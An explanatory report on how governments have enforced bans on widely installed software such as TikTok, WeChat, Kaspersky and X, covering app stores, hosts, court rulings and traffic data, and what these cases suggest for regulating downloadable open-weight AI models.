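# Bans on widely installed software: which enforcement points worked, and what they predict for downloadable AI models

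## How a government can restrict software people already have

A software ban is a legal restriction on supplying, running or using a program. Governments have aimed such bans at the video app TikTok, the messaging apps WeChat and Telegram, the social network X and the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky. They have also targeted virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server and can make a blocked site reachable. In most of these cases, millions of people already had the program when the order came. Keeping it off the market was not enough, because that does not remove the copies already on people's devices, known as the installed base. A government therefore has to work out whom it can order to do what.

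Governments seldom start with the users. *Internet Points of Control*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2003), follows data from the source through the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle and the recipient's provider to the recipient, and examines whom a government could pressure at several of these stages. Individuals are awkward targets because they have no compliance department to warn them, they see many others doing the same thing, and identifying them costs money. Zittrain compares this to sales tax, which a state collects fairly easily from merchants, while buyers rarely pay the equivalent tax they owe on goods from a seller outside the state's reach. Governments therefore tend to direct their orders at companies. Here, an enforcement point is any party or place where a government can apply a restriction, and an intermediary is a company that stands between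 a program's maker and its user.

### One app, from its maker to its user

The maker of a short-video app submits it to an app store, where people download it. New versions reach their phones from the store or from an update server. Whenever someone opens the app, it fetches videos from operating servers, which the maker owns or rents from a hosting company, and the user's internet provider carries the traffic. A payment firm handles subscriptions and purchases. The last party in this chain is the phone's owner.

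An order to the maker can be the most powerful kind if the maker can still change the copies it has sold. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) describes two American cases. In 2001 a federal court ordered the internet company AOL to prevent users of AOL 6.0 from completing an online session until a live update had removed a disputed music player from their copies. In 2006 a court in Texas gave the satellite company EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing television boxes its customers had at home. EchoStar was able to do this because the boxes regularly contacted its server for new software, but when Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and no box had yet lost the function. A court can also forbid further sales, and a legislature can force a divestiture, which requires the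 owner to sell the product or lose the market. But a maker in another country may ignore the judgment.

App stores are easier for a government to reach. The American law on TikTok, a note in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update the app through a store, or to provide hosting that enables any of this, for users in the United States. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. A store that had served a million such users could face a penalty of up to $5 billion, which gives it a strong reason to comply.

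iClarified's *Apple Confirms TikTok Ban in the U.S. With New Support Document* (2025) reproduces in full Apple's notice to customers about how compliance would affect installed copies. The apps would stay on people's devices, but users could no longer update them, buy anything in them, download them again after deleting them, or restore them on a new device. 9to5Mac pointed out that TikTok would not carry over to a new iPhone even if the owner transferred their data. Removing an app from a store, or delisting it, therefore reduces the number of installed copies about as fast as people break, reset and replace their phones.

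TikTok still stopped working on American phones that same weekend. MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025) reports that TikTok itself had made the app unavailable to users in the country. The installed copies were intact, but the service they depended on was off. An order to shut off the servers, whether it is directed at the maker or the hosting company, affects every copy at once, including those obtained outside the app store. However, a company abroad may take over the hosting.

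Cutting off updates alone works more slowly. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software to American customers, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), people who kept using the product would face no legal penalty but would bear the security risk themselves. An antivirus program without updates still runs, but the list of known threats it checks files against becomes increasingly out of date.

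In network blocking, internet providers refuse or disrupt connections to a service but the app stays on the phone. A VPN may restore the connection, so a government that blocks a service soon has to decide what to do about VPNs. Brazil's order against X on 30 August 2024 covered several enforcement points at once. Fortune (2024) reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes gave the telecommunications regulator 24 hours to implement the ban, gave internet providers five days to block the platform and Apple and Google five days to remove the app, and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $8,900) for anyone who reached X through a VPN. He soon withdrew the demands concerning app stores and VPN apps, according to Platformer's *X gets banned in Brazil*.

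Payment firms can also cut off a seller's income. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a book chapter on websites that sell counterfeit goods, calls Visa, MasterCard and PayPal especially powerful regulators because a site that loses them can hardly find a replacement. Kesari, writing on intermediaries as gatekeepers, includes the US Treasury's sanctions list among the tools for blocking transactions with foreign cybercriminals. Blocking payments doesn't directly affect a program already on a device. A subscription app may stop working when the subscription lapses, and a maker without income may eventually close its servers, but a free program with no running costs has no payments to block.

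That leaves the device owner, who can delete the copy. A government can effectively order deletion on devices it owns. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security directed federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products, seven years before the Commerce Department took action affecting private customers. American authorities have held back from giving such orders to the general public. The TikTok law states that it does not authorize the Attorney General to pursue individual users. Brazil's daily fine for using a VPN to reach X did target individuals, but enforcing it would have required identifying them.

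### Software that needs a server and software that does not

How much these orders achieve depends heavily on the kind of program. The video app is server-dependent software, which stops working or loses most of its value without its operator's servers. A file converter that turns documents into PDFs on the user's own computer is standalone software, which keeps working without its maker's servers. Delisting the converter doesn't affect installed copies. Neither does closing the maker's servers or blocking network traffic, since a conversion sends nothing over the network. If the converter never checks for updates, even a cooperative maker can't disable installed copies. Any user who still has the installation file can also pass it to others.

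For the converter, then, an order can end existing use only if it targets the device owner. Zittrain made a similar argument in 2008 about ordinary personal computers, on which people can run any code they like. He argued that a regulator must either accept much leakier enforcement on these machines or pay for measures aimed at individuals.

The division is not sharp. Antivirus software runs on the user's machine but depends on fresh threat data, so it belongs with server-dependent software even though it fails gradually. Apple warned in its TikTok notice that apps without updates might become incompatible with later versions of the phone's operating system, and the converter could likewise stop working when its owner upgrades the computer. But that may take years, and a determined owner can keep an old machine.

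An AI model can be on either side of this line, depending on how its developer releases it. A model's weights are the numerical parameters, set by training, that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. Running a model takes more than its weights, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. In this report, an open-weight model is one whose trained weights are published for anyone to download and run, with those other parts assumed to be included.

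An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the code used to train them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The missing training code hardly matters for enforcement, because nobody needs it to run the finished model. The licence also matters less than one might expect. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's terms forbade it.

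A downloaded open-weight model is standalone in the same sense as the converter. It can work without a reliable internet connection, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts among the benefits of releasing weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access, or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can also alter it and redistribute the result without the developer knowing.

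However, many people use open-weight models through a model host, a company that stores the files for download or runs the models on its own computers for customers. Someone who uses a model on a host's computers depends on a server as much as the video app's user does, although another host can load the same weights. Whether people can run a model themselves also depends on its size. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times larger than others. A small model may run on a laptop, but the largest need hardware that few private people own. That hardware is a possible enforcement point, even though the weights are free to copy.

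### Four meanings of "the ban worked"

People who disagree about whether a ban worked often have different results in mind. They may mean that the product became unavailable through its normal channels, that new installs fell, that active use fell, or that the ban reduced the harm the government had cited. Each result is measured with different data, and a ban can achieve one without achieving another.

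Suppose a chat app has 100 users in some country. In an ordinary month, 8 new users install it and 8 existing users give it up, so the total stays at 100. The government then orders the app stores to delist it. The next month, one person installs it with a foreign store account, and only 4 people give it up. The other 4 who would have left keep it because they know they could not easily get it back. New installs have fallen from 8 to 1, which most people would call a success, but active users have fallen only from 100 to 97. If the same numbers held every month, 64 people would still be using the app after a year. The ban's measured effect therefore depends on whether one counts new installs or active users and, for active users, on when one counts them.

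Now suppose the government banned the app because its foreign owner could read users' messages. After the first month, 97 people are still exposed. The government then has the servers cut off, and all 97 stop using the app, but 90 of them move to another one whose owner shares data with the same foreign state. Researchers call this displacement. Measured by active use, the ban has succeeded completely, but it has barely reduced the harm.

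A restriction can also reduce danger much more than it reduces use. If 5 of an app's 100 users are officials with access to secrets, deleting the app from their phones lowers use by only 5 percent but may remove most of the danger. The 2017 Kaspersky directive was based on roughly this logic.

Harm is the hardest of the four to measure, and outsiders often cannot check it at all. The TikTok law lets the President add other apps on national security grounds after a public report to Congress, but that report must contain a classified annex. Harm is also hard to measure when a restriction reduces one risk and increases another. The Commerce Department issued its 2024 Kaspersky order partly out of concern that the company could use its products to install malicious software. If Kaspersky obeys, ending updates should prevent this even on machines that still run the program, but it also leaves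 those machines less protected against everyone else. We cannot tell which effect is larger by counting residual use, the use that continues after a restriction takes effect.

### Why the quiet cases count

Failed bans are easier to find than successful ones. Users post about how they got round a block, and reporters have a story, but there is little to report when a company removes a product and its customers drift to a substitute. This selection bias can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose a researcher knows of 5 bans that relied on delisting, all failures, and concludes that delisting fails. If another 20 countries delisted an app and its use died out, delisting failed in only 5 of 25 cases.

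Zittrain found a sign of such quiet compliance in December 2002. American law requires producers of pornography to keep records of performers' ages and identities, and to say publicly that they do. A Google search for the statute's citation gave about 113,000 results, and the overwhelming majority appeared to be statements of compliance on pornographic websites. These statements don't prove that the records exist, but they suggest that a large and not especially law-abiding trade had changed its behaviour without much notice.

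App stores offer larger examples. Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* (2024) reported research finding that more than 60 percent of the world's 100 leading apps, including WhatsApp and Google Maps, were unavailable or inaccessible in Apple's Chinese store. Hyperdimensional's *Who Governs the Internet?* describes India's removal of TikTok as fairly easy because the government could order Apple and Google to do it, and treats China's action against VPN apps on smartphones the same way. Both sources cover availability, the weakest of the four tests, and neither measures how many people kept using apps they had already installed.

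Counting successful bans can mislead. A ban may succeed because good substitutes existed, few people cared about the product, or the government already firmly controlled the country's networks. A ban that succeeded in China for one of these reasons is weak evidence of what the same order would do in Brazil. The cases in the table differ in these respects, as well as in which parties the governments pressed.

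| Software | Government | Date of order or law | Main enforcement points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN apps | China | 2017 | App store |
| Kaspersky antivirus | United States | 2017 (federal agencies); June 2024 (private customers) | Device owner; supplier |
| Telegram | Russia | 2018 | Internet providers |
| TikTok | India | 2020 | App stores |
| WeChat | United States | 2020 | App stores and hosts |
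| TikTok | United States | April 2024, in force January 2025 | App stores and hosts |
| X | Brazil | August 2024 | Internet providers; VPN users |

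## Statutes and court records: WeChat and TikTok in the United States

The United States has twice tried to force out a Chinese-owned app that millions of Americans already used, by presidential order in 2020 and by an act of Congress in 2024. Federal courts blocked the 2020 orders before any prohibitions took effect. The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law, but the President then declined to enforce it for a year while investors arranged a purchase. Both attempts put the legal duties on companies and exempted users.

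### The orders of August 2020

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat prohibit transactions involving foreign-owned property. President Trump declared an emergency over foreign communications technology in May 2019. On 6 August 2020 he relied on that declaration to issue two orders, one about WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, and one about TikTok, owned by ByteDance. His main stated concern was that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain the large amounts of data the apps collected on Americans. He also cited censorship and disinformation.

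Neither order specified which transactions it prohibited. Trump gave Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross 45 days to identify them. The WeChat order covered only Tencent's dealings related to WeChat and did not affect its other American business, while the TikTok order covered any transaction with ByteDance, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed*.

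Ross published his lists on 18 September. For WeChat, he prohibited six activities within the United States. App stores could not distribute the app or its updates. Hosting companies could not support it, and neither could content delivery networks, which keep copies of data close to users so that it loads quickly. Network operators could not make direct arrangements to carry its traffic. Companies could not offer services that moved money through the app to or from people in the country, and developers could not use WeChat's code or functions in other software. A seventh item allowed for later additions.

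The list applied only to business-to-business transactions. People could still legally exchange messages and money, and American companies could still use WeChat in China. According to Mayer Brown, an unnamed Commerce official expected some users to find ways to keep using the app and said the department would not prosecute them, because it wanted use to decline over time. But Ross said publicly that WeChat would be shut down for all practical purposes. Nobody found out which forecast was right. That would have depended on how well Tencent could serve Americans from servers abroad, which the list did not cover.

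### The WeChat injunction

On 19 September, the day before the WeChat prohibitions were due to begin, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked all six nationwide. American users had brought the case, *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Her ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are while a case continues. To get it, the users had to raise serious questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and show that the ban would harm them much more than a delay would harm the government. They did not have to prove that the ban was unconstitutional.

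On their speech claim, the users argued to Beeler that closing their community's main channel of communication was censorship in advance, which courts almost never allow. The government replied that they could switch to other apps. But China blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, so WeChat was often the only way to reach family there, and many of the 19 million regular American users had limited English. Elaine Peng, one of the plaintiffs, ran a mental health charity with more than 400 clients, most of whom were elderly, spoke limited English, or both. She had spent about a month trying to move them to other apps, but most could not switch.

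Beeler then assessed the ban as the government described it, as a measure unrelated to what people said on WeChat. Such a measure has to serve a significant interest, leave people adequate ways to communicate, and avoid burdening much more speech than necessary. She accepted that national security was a significant interest and that China's activities raised real concerns, but said the government had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for every American user would address them. She also pointed to narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices, as Australia had done, or taking other steps on data security. The first option resembles the 2017 directive on Kaspersky.

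The finding on substitutes matters beyond this case because it is hard to move users off an app when they have no alternative. The lack of an alternative made the WeChat ban harder to defend in court, and users without one would probably have tried hardest to get around it.

The Justice Department asked to enforce the ban, or at least the part about app stores, during an appeal. Goldman reports in *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO* that the department supplied extra evidence about national security. But the injunction held, and President Biden revoked both orders of 6 August in June 2021. The case therefore provides no evidence of how a ban would have affected WeChat use, but it shows that a court may demand evidence that a total ban would reduce the harm the government cites, and that general evidence about the foreign state may not be enough.

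### The TikTok injunctions

Ross planned to restrict TikTok in two phases. App stores would have to stop distributing and updating it on 27 September, and the prohibitions on hosting, content delivery, network arrangements and use of its code would follow on 12 November. According to *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he chose this order because he considered the store ban the easiest part to implement and the one with the biggest effect on security risk, and because he wanted to leave time to negotiate a sale.

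Removing TikTok from app stores would have limited the growth of the risk more than it reduced the existing risk. TikTok was gaining 424,000 American users a day when Trump issued the order. At that rate, a store ban in force for the 46 days between the two phases would have kept out about 19.5 million new users. But more than 100 million Americans already used TikTok, and their copies would have kept working and collecting data.

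TikTok and ByteDance sued, and Judge Carl Nichols decided the case on the wording of IEEPA without ruling on free speech. Two of the statute's exceptions mattered here. A president may not use it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", either personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import and export of information and informational materials, such as films, photographs and news feeds.

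Congress had added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after customs officers seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. It extended the exception in 1994 to cover any format or medium. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained that the word "indirectly" was important because Congress wanted to stop the government from defending restrictions on publications as side effects of ordinary trade sanctions, as it had routinely done before 1988.

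The government nevertheless made a similar argument for the TikTok ban, saying that Ross had prohibited only commercial transactions between companies and had taken no action against users. Nichols answered that the prohibitions were at least indirect regulation, because their purpose and effect was to reduce the number of Americans sharing material on TikTok, eventually to zero. The government also argued that users' messages had value because their presence benefited TikTok. Nichols replied that this reading would leave the exception for personal communications protecting nothing, since every letter is worth something to the mail carrier.

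A more serious objection was that if the exceptions protected any platform that carries expression, a hostile state could dominate the country's data services and the president could not use IEEPA to stop it. Nichols thought this objection had some merit but found no support for it in the statute's text. He granted the injunction on 27 September, hours before the store ban was due to begin, and limited it to that ban because the other prohibitions would not take effect for weeks.

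*Marland* dealt with those later prohibitions. Three TikTok creators, one of whom earned $5,000 to $10,000 per promotional video, persuaded the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania to block the whole list on 30 October. The government had earlier told the court that the November measures would prevent people from using the app, but by then it was arguing that they might only slow the app down at first. It also cited a case in which a court had upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba even though they stopped a man from going there to buy posters. The Pennsylvania court distinguished that case because travel had only a tangential connection to importing posters, whereas TikTok existed to carry the material that the statute protected.

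On 17 November 2020 the Commerce Department announced it would not put the prohibitions into effect while the injunction stood. On 7 December Nichols himself blocked the remaining prohibitions, in the second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He also found that the department had probably broken administrative law by failing to consider workable alternatives, according to *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

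The judges disagreed about IEEPA. On the record before her, Beeler could not conclude that withdrawing technical support from WeChat prohibited personal communication, although the two lists covered nearly the same companies and activities. Her injunction therefore rested on the Constitution, which Congress cannot override. The TikTok injunctions rested on limits that Congress had placed on the president, which Congress could avoid by passing its own ban.

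Trump had issued a separate order on 14 August 2020 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. The law firm O'Melveny noted in *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* (2020) that Nichols's September injunction did not affect this order. The government extended the November deadline twice, and ByteDance challenged the order in court. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), an appeals court put that challenge on hold in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could review the matter. ByteDance then negotiated with officials through 2021 and 2022 over an agreement that would have let it keep TikTok under security conditions, but the officials decided that its proposal did not reduce the risks enough.

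### The 2024 divest-or-ban law

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA) in April 2024, by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The law named ByteDance and TikTok and gave them 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a sale that met its conditions. After that date, the prohibitions on app stores and hosting companies would begin, but a later qualifying sale by ByteDance would end them.

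PAFACA restricts fewer activities than the 2020 lists did.

| Activity in the United States | WeChat list, 2020 | TikTok list, 2020 | PAFACA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store distribution and updates | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Hosting | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Content delivery | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not named |
| Direct arrangements to carry traffic | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not named |
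| Payments through the app | Prohibited | Not named | Not named |
| Use of the app's code in other software | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not named |
| Use by individuals | Exempt | Exempt | No enforcement against users |

The shorter list still covers the two services that a mobile app with a central server needs most. It defines hosting broadly, including cloud computing and the servers that connect web addresses to machines. However, the prohibition applies to services carried out within US borders. On its face, it does not bind a company that hosts the app entirely from abroad, and it doesn't require internet providers to block the connection.

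At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user, a company whose violation reached all of TikTok's 170 million American users could owe:

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850,000,000,000

The law firm Pillsbury made the same calculation for 150 million users and got $750 billion. These figures are maximums, and a court could impose far less. A store would be liable only for users who had obtained or updated TikTok as a result of its own violation, while a host running the central servers might be liable for nearly all users. Each company would face its own penalty. Even one percent of the $850 billion maximum would be $8.5 billion, probably much more than a store or host could expect to earn from carrying one app.

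Only one part of the law made it easier for people to leave TikTok. It required ByteDance, before the ban began, to give any American user who asked a copy of their account data in a form that other software could read. The penalty was up to $500 for each user it failed to provide with data, or up to $85 billion for all 170 million.

The law also lets the President designate other apps, but only if they come from a company that has more than a million monthly active users and whose service lets people create accounts and share content with one another. A downloaded open-weight model does not seem to meet that description.

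### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

The Supreme Court rejected the challenges from TikTok and a group of its users on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, with no dissents. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law. It then applied the same general kind of test that Beeler used in her second analysis, but reached the opposite result.

The justices first concluded that Congress was not regulating speech because of its content. The law applied because of who controlled TikTok, and TikTok could not escape it by changing what appeared on the platform. The government also wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million people, a purpose unrelated to expression. If a user gave TikTok access to their contact list, for instance, the app could read the names, photographs and job titles in it, including those of people who had never installed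 TikTok.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the company for spying because it had better ways to get such information. The Supreme Court gave substantial weight to Congress's contrary prediction, which it found to be a reasonable inference from the evidence, and did not require proof that China had already used TikTok this way. The Court also said the government could reject narrower options, such as disclosure rules or the security agreement ByteDance had proposed, because it did not have to choose the least restrictive one. It described PAFACA as a conditional ban because a sale would let the platform keep operating.

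By the time of the TikTok ruling in 2025, Congress had passed a law that offered a way to keep the app, and the government had spent years negotiating over alternatives. The Supreme Court was also more willing than Judge Beeler had been in 2020 to defer on whether a ban would address the danger. WeChat's users had shown that they had no practical substitute, a point that played little part in the TikTok ruling. The 2025 decision therefore does not prove that Beeler was wrong, or that a law against another program would survive. The Court called its holding narrow, and it did not have to decide whether computer code is protected speech.

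The government also justified the law by arguing that China might secretly use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans saw. The Court did not rule on whether that reason was acceptable, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It also relied on data collection to uphold the restriction on cooperating over the algorithm, since ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China and had declined to stop.

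Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law would achieve its aim. He wrote that a determined adversary might replace one lost surveillance app with another. A count of TikTok's users could not show this kind of displacement, in which the supplier switches to a new app.

### A year without enforcement

As president-elect, Trump had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban. The Court ruled without mentioning his request, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*. TikTok shut down only briefly on the weekend of the deadline, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

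On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He followed this with four more orders.

| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

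PAFACA allows only one extension, of up to 90 days, although people usually call each of Trump's orders an extension. To grant it, the President must certify to Congress that a path to a sale has been identified, that there is evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements are in place. Even a properly certified extension would have ended on 19 April 2025. Under the law, the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue penalties when an investigation finds one. Trump's orders left the legal duties of stores and hosts unchanged and suspended only their enforcement.

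Even if one president declined to sue the companies, his successor could, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. The Justice Department therefore sent letters assuring Apple, Google and other companies that they had not broken the law and would incur no liability for supporting TikTok. In some letters, Attorney General Pam Bondi also gave up any claims the government might have had. The letters, which became public in July 2025, relied on the view that enforcing the ban would interfere with the President's constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs.

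That claim is contestable because it would let a president set aside a statute that the Supreme Court had just unanimously upheld. No court ruled on the claim. The assurances were enough to get Apple and Google to restore TikTok to their stores, but only after several weeks. The delay suggests that the threat of an enormous penalty still influenced them after the President had promised not to impose it.

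The law remained in force. The US Department of Justice's web page *Foreign Adversary Apps*, updated on 30 September 2025, still described supporting a foreign-controlled app as generally unlawful and named the department's National Security Division as the enforcer. Stores and hosts had been effective enforcement points in January, when they expected penalties, but for the rest of the year they distributed and supported the same app under the same law.

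### The joint venture

A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026, one day before the last suspension was due to expire. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15 percent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, and other investors, including affiliates of existing ByteDance shareholders, hold the remaining 35.1 percent.

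ByteDance's share is just below the limit in PAFACA, which treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies based in an adversary country together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly. Another 0.1 percent in Chinese hands would reach that limit. The law also covers a company that is subject to their direction or control, whatever the size of their stake.

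The venture is responsible for American users' data, which Oracle stores, and for decisions about content. It also retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American data in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance did not sell the algorithm outright. In September 2025, Chinese officials had described the planned arrangement as a licence to use it. TikTok's global business kept some American activities, including advertising and online shopping.

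There is a good case that the law worked. ByteDance had resisted a sale since 2020 and gave up majority ownership only after Congress made access to the American market depend on it. The new owners can control where data goes, which was the concern the Supreme Court relied on. Americans also kept an app that more than half the country used. On this reading, the aim was to change who controlled TikTok, and the threat of a ban was enough to do that, so it doesn't matter that the ban was hardly ever in effect. The President also accepted the deal as a qualifying sale in his order of 25 September 2025.

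The opposing case depends on the rest of the legal definition of a qualifying sale. Under the text of PAFACA reproduced in the notes to Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), the sale must end foreign control and prevent any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates in the adversary country, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A continuing licence from ByteDance, together with a shared advertising business, looks very much like such a relationship.

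Supporters of the deal can answer that using a copy of an algorithm is different from cooperating with its maker. That would be persuasive if ByteDance handed over the code once and the venture's own engineers now maintain it, but much less so if ByteDance still supplies updates. Retraining changes how the system ranks videos, but it does not reveal everything the surrounding code can do. Gorsuch had noted evidence that TikTok's software might be too large and complex for the authorities to detect violations, and a change of owner does not make it simpler. Outsiders cannot settle the question from ownership shares, and the companies have not published the full agreements.

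On the available evidence, the law changed TikTok's ownership and probably reduced China's access to data, but it is doubtful that it ended the relationship over the algorithm. A court may never decide whether it did. PAFACA lets the President determine whether a sale qualifies, and anyone challenging a determination has 90 days to file in the federal appeals court in Washington. If the September 2025 order counts as the determination, that period ended on 24 December, about a month before the joint venture took over.

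## Traffic data after the supplier was shut out: TikTok and Kaspersky

Americans lost access to TikTok only once during the long legal dispute, for about 14 hours in January 2025. Network companies measured the outage closely, so it is a good record of how fast use falls when a supplier stops serving a country. It was too short to show which services users would have settled on. India's 2020 ban is better evidence of that because it has kept TikTok out for years. Kaspersky left the United States more slowly, in 2024, because an antivirus program keeps running for a while after its maker stops supplying it.

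### TikTok's 14 hours offline

No internet provider had orders to block TikTok in the United States. TikTok turned off its own service there on the evening of 18 January, shortly before PAFACA's prohibitions took effect. Fortune's *TikTok goes dark for US users, disappears from app stores* (2025) describes this as the company's choice. ByteDance also disabled several of its other apps there that night, including the video editor CapCut and the workplace app Lark.

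TikTok was partly forced to go dark, because from 19 January hosts such as Oracle could not legally support the app. To stay online, it would have needed companies willing to risk the penalties, or servers abroad. When it announced its return the day after shutting down, it said it was acting in agreement with its service providers, and thanked Trump for assuring them that they would not be punished. But TikTok also had a political reason to go dark early and all at once. Fortune noted that a sudden loss might prompt users to demand a reprieve. The outage is therefore good evidence of how quickly a willing supplier can cut people off, but weaker evidence of what hosts would do to a supplier that wanted to stay online.

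The best public record comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs a free service for looking up the numerical address a phone needs to connect to a name such as tiktok.com. Tomé (2025), in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, compared American lookups for TikTok and related ByteDance services with their level before the shutdown.

| Eastern time | Event | Lookups compared with before |
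|---|---|---|
| 18 January, 22:30 | Shutdown begins | Down by as much as 85% |
| 19 January, 12:30 | TikTok announces its return | Near shutdown level for several more hours |
| 20 January, 01:00 | Short spike | 25% below |
| 20 January, 10:00 | Recovery continues | 18% below |
| 20 January, 12:00 | Trump's inauguration | 12% below |
| 21 January, 00:00 | Recovery continues | 7% below |

An installed app may keep looking up its server's address even if the server sends nothing back, and many people probably kept opening TikTok during the outage to see whether it had returned. The lookups that continued therefore don't mean that 15 percent of users were still watching videos. Cloudflare's data also excludes everyone whose phone uses a different lookup service. The figures are more reliable for the timing of the collapse than for the number of people affected.

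Cloudflare also measured the traffic reaching it from ByteDance's own network in the United States. This traffic fell by as much as 95 percent and was still about 80 percent below its old level after the app came back. Tomé suggests that ByteDance may have switched to other ways of carrying its data. Someone watching only this measure would have wrongly concluded that most of the shutdown was permanent.

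The outage also helps separate the effect of the servers from that of the stores. Apple and Google removed TikTok the same weekend but did not restore it until 14 February (Donati and Fong, 2025). Use collapsed when the servers went off and returned when they came back on. By 21 January, lookups were within 7 percent of normal, although nobody could download the app from either store. Two days is far too short for a delisting to shrink an installed base, so this comparison shows only the immediate effect.

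### RedNote and the larger apps

The move that got the most attention was to RedNote, a Chinese social media app known in China as Xiaohongshu, and it began before TikTok went down. In *TikTok ban takes hold*, Tomé (2025) reported that American lookups for TikTok alternatives, led by RedNote, had been rising since 13 January and were 116 percent above the previous week's level on 15 January. In a later post, he put the peak at 291 percent, on the day of the shutdown. The hourly figures for that day show a rise of no more than 74 percent, and Tomé does not explain the difference, so it is clearer that lookups rose than by how much. After TikTok began to return, the increase shrank to 17 percent.

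Lookups for these apps also rose in countries where TikTok was working normally, by 142 percent in Germany and 1,200 percent in Mexico, so some of the American growth must also have come from curiosity about an app in the news.

Most of the time that Americans would have spent on TikTok probably went to apps they already had. YouTube studied people who tried to open TikTok, found it down and opened something else within five minutes. They spent the most time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. Americans used Instagram 58 or 72 percent more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measurement. RedNote's percentage increase was larger, but it started from a much smaller base. If people spent 1 million hours a day on a small app and 100 million on a large one, a 291 percent rise would add 2.9 million hours to the small app, while a 58 percent rise would add 58 million to the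 large one.

*Refugees of the Digital Space* (Feng, Dong and Lei, 2025) followed the people who did go to RedNote. The researchers searched the app for posts with phrases such as "TikTok refugee", identified 1,299 users in the United States from their profiles and language, and collected posts through June. Daily posts peaked at 2,106 on 19 January, fell 97 percent to 64 on 4 April, and then stayed low and fairly steady. Most of the users had become inactive.

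The sample consists of people who publicly joined a passing event, so it may exaggerate the decline. It also measures posting, and people who stop posting may still watch. Even so, the decline is steep enough that a large, lasting migration is unlikely, at least among people who joined publicly. TikTok's return is the obvious explanation, although the unfamiliar app and foreign setting may have put people off anyway.

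RedNote matters more for judging the law than one would expect from its numbers, because people who moved there, unlike those who moved to Instagram, took the same kind of data risk with a different Chinese company.

Advertisers also left TikTok, and some stayed away longer than users did. Donati and Fong treated the outage as a natural experiment and examined about 30,000 advertisers in Meta's public ad library. The price of showing an ad a thousand times on Meta's platforms rose by 10 percent overnight and stayed up through the following week. Larger advertisers increased their spending there much more than small ones and kept it up after TikTok returned, while many small ones cut back or left.

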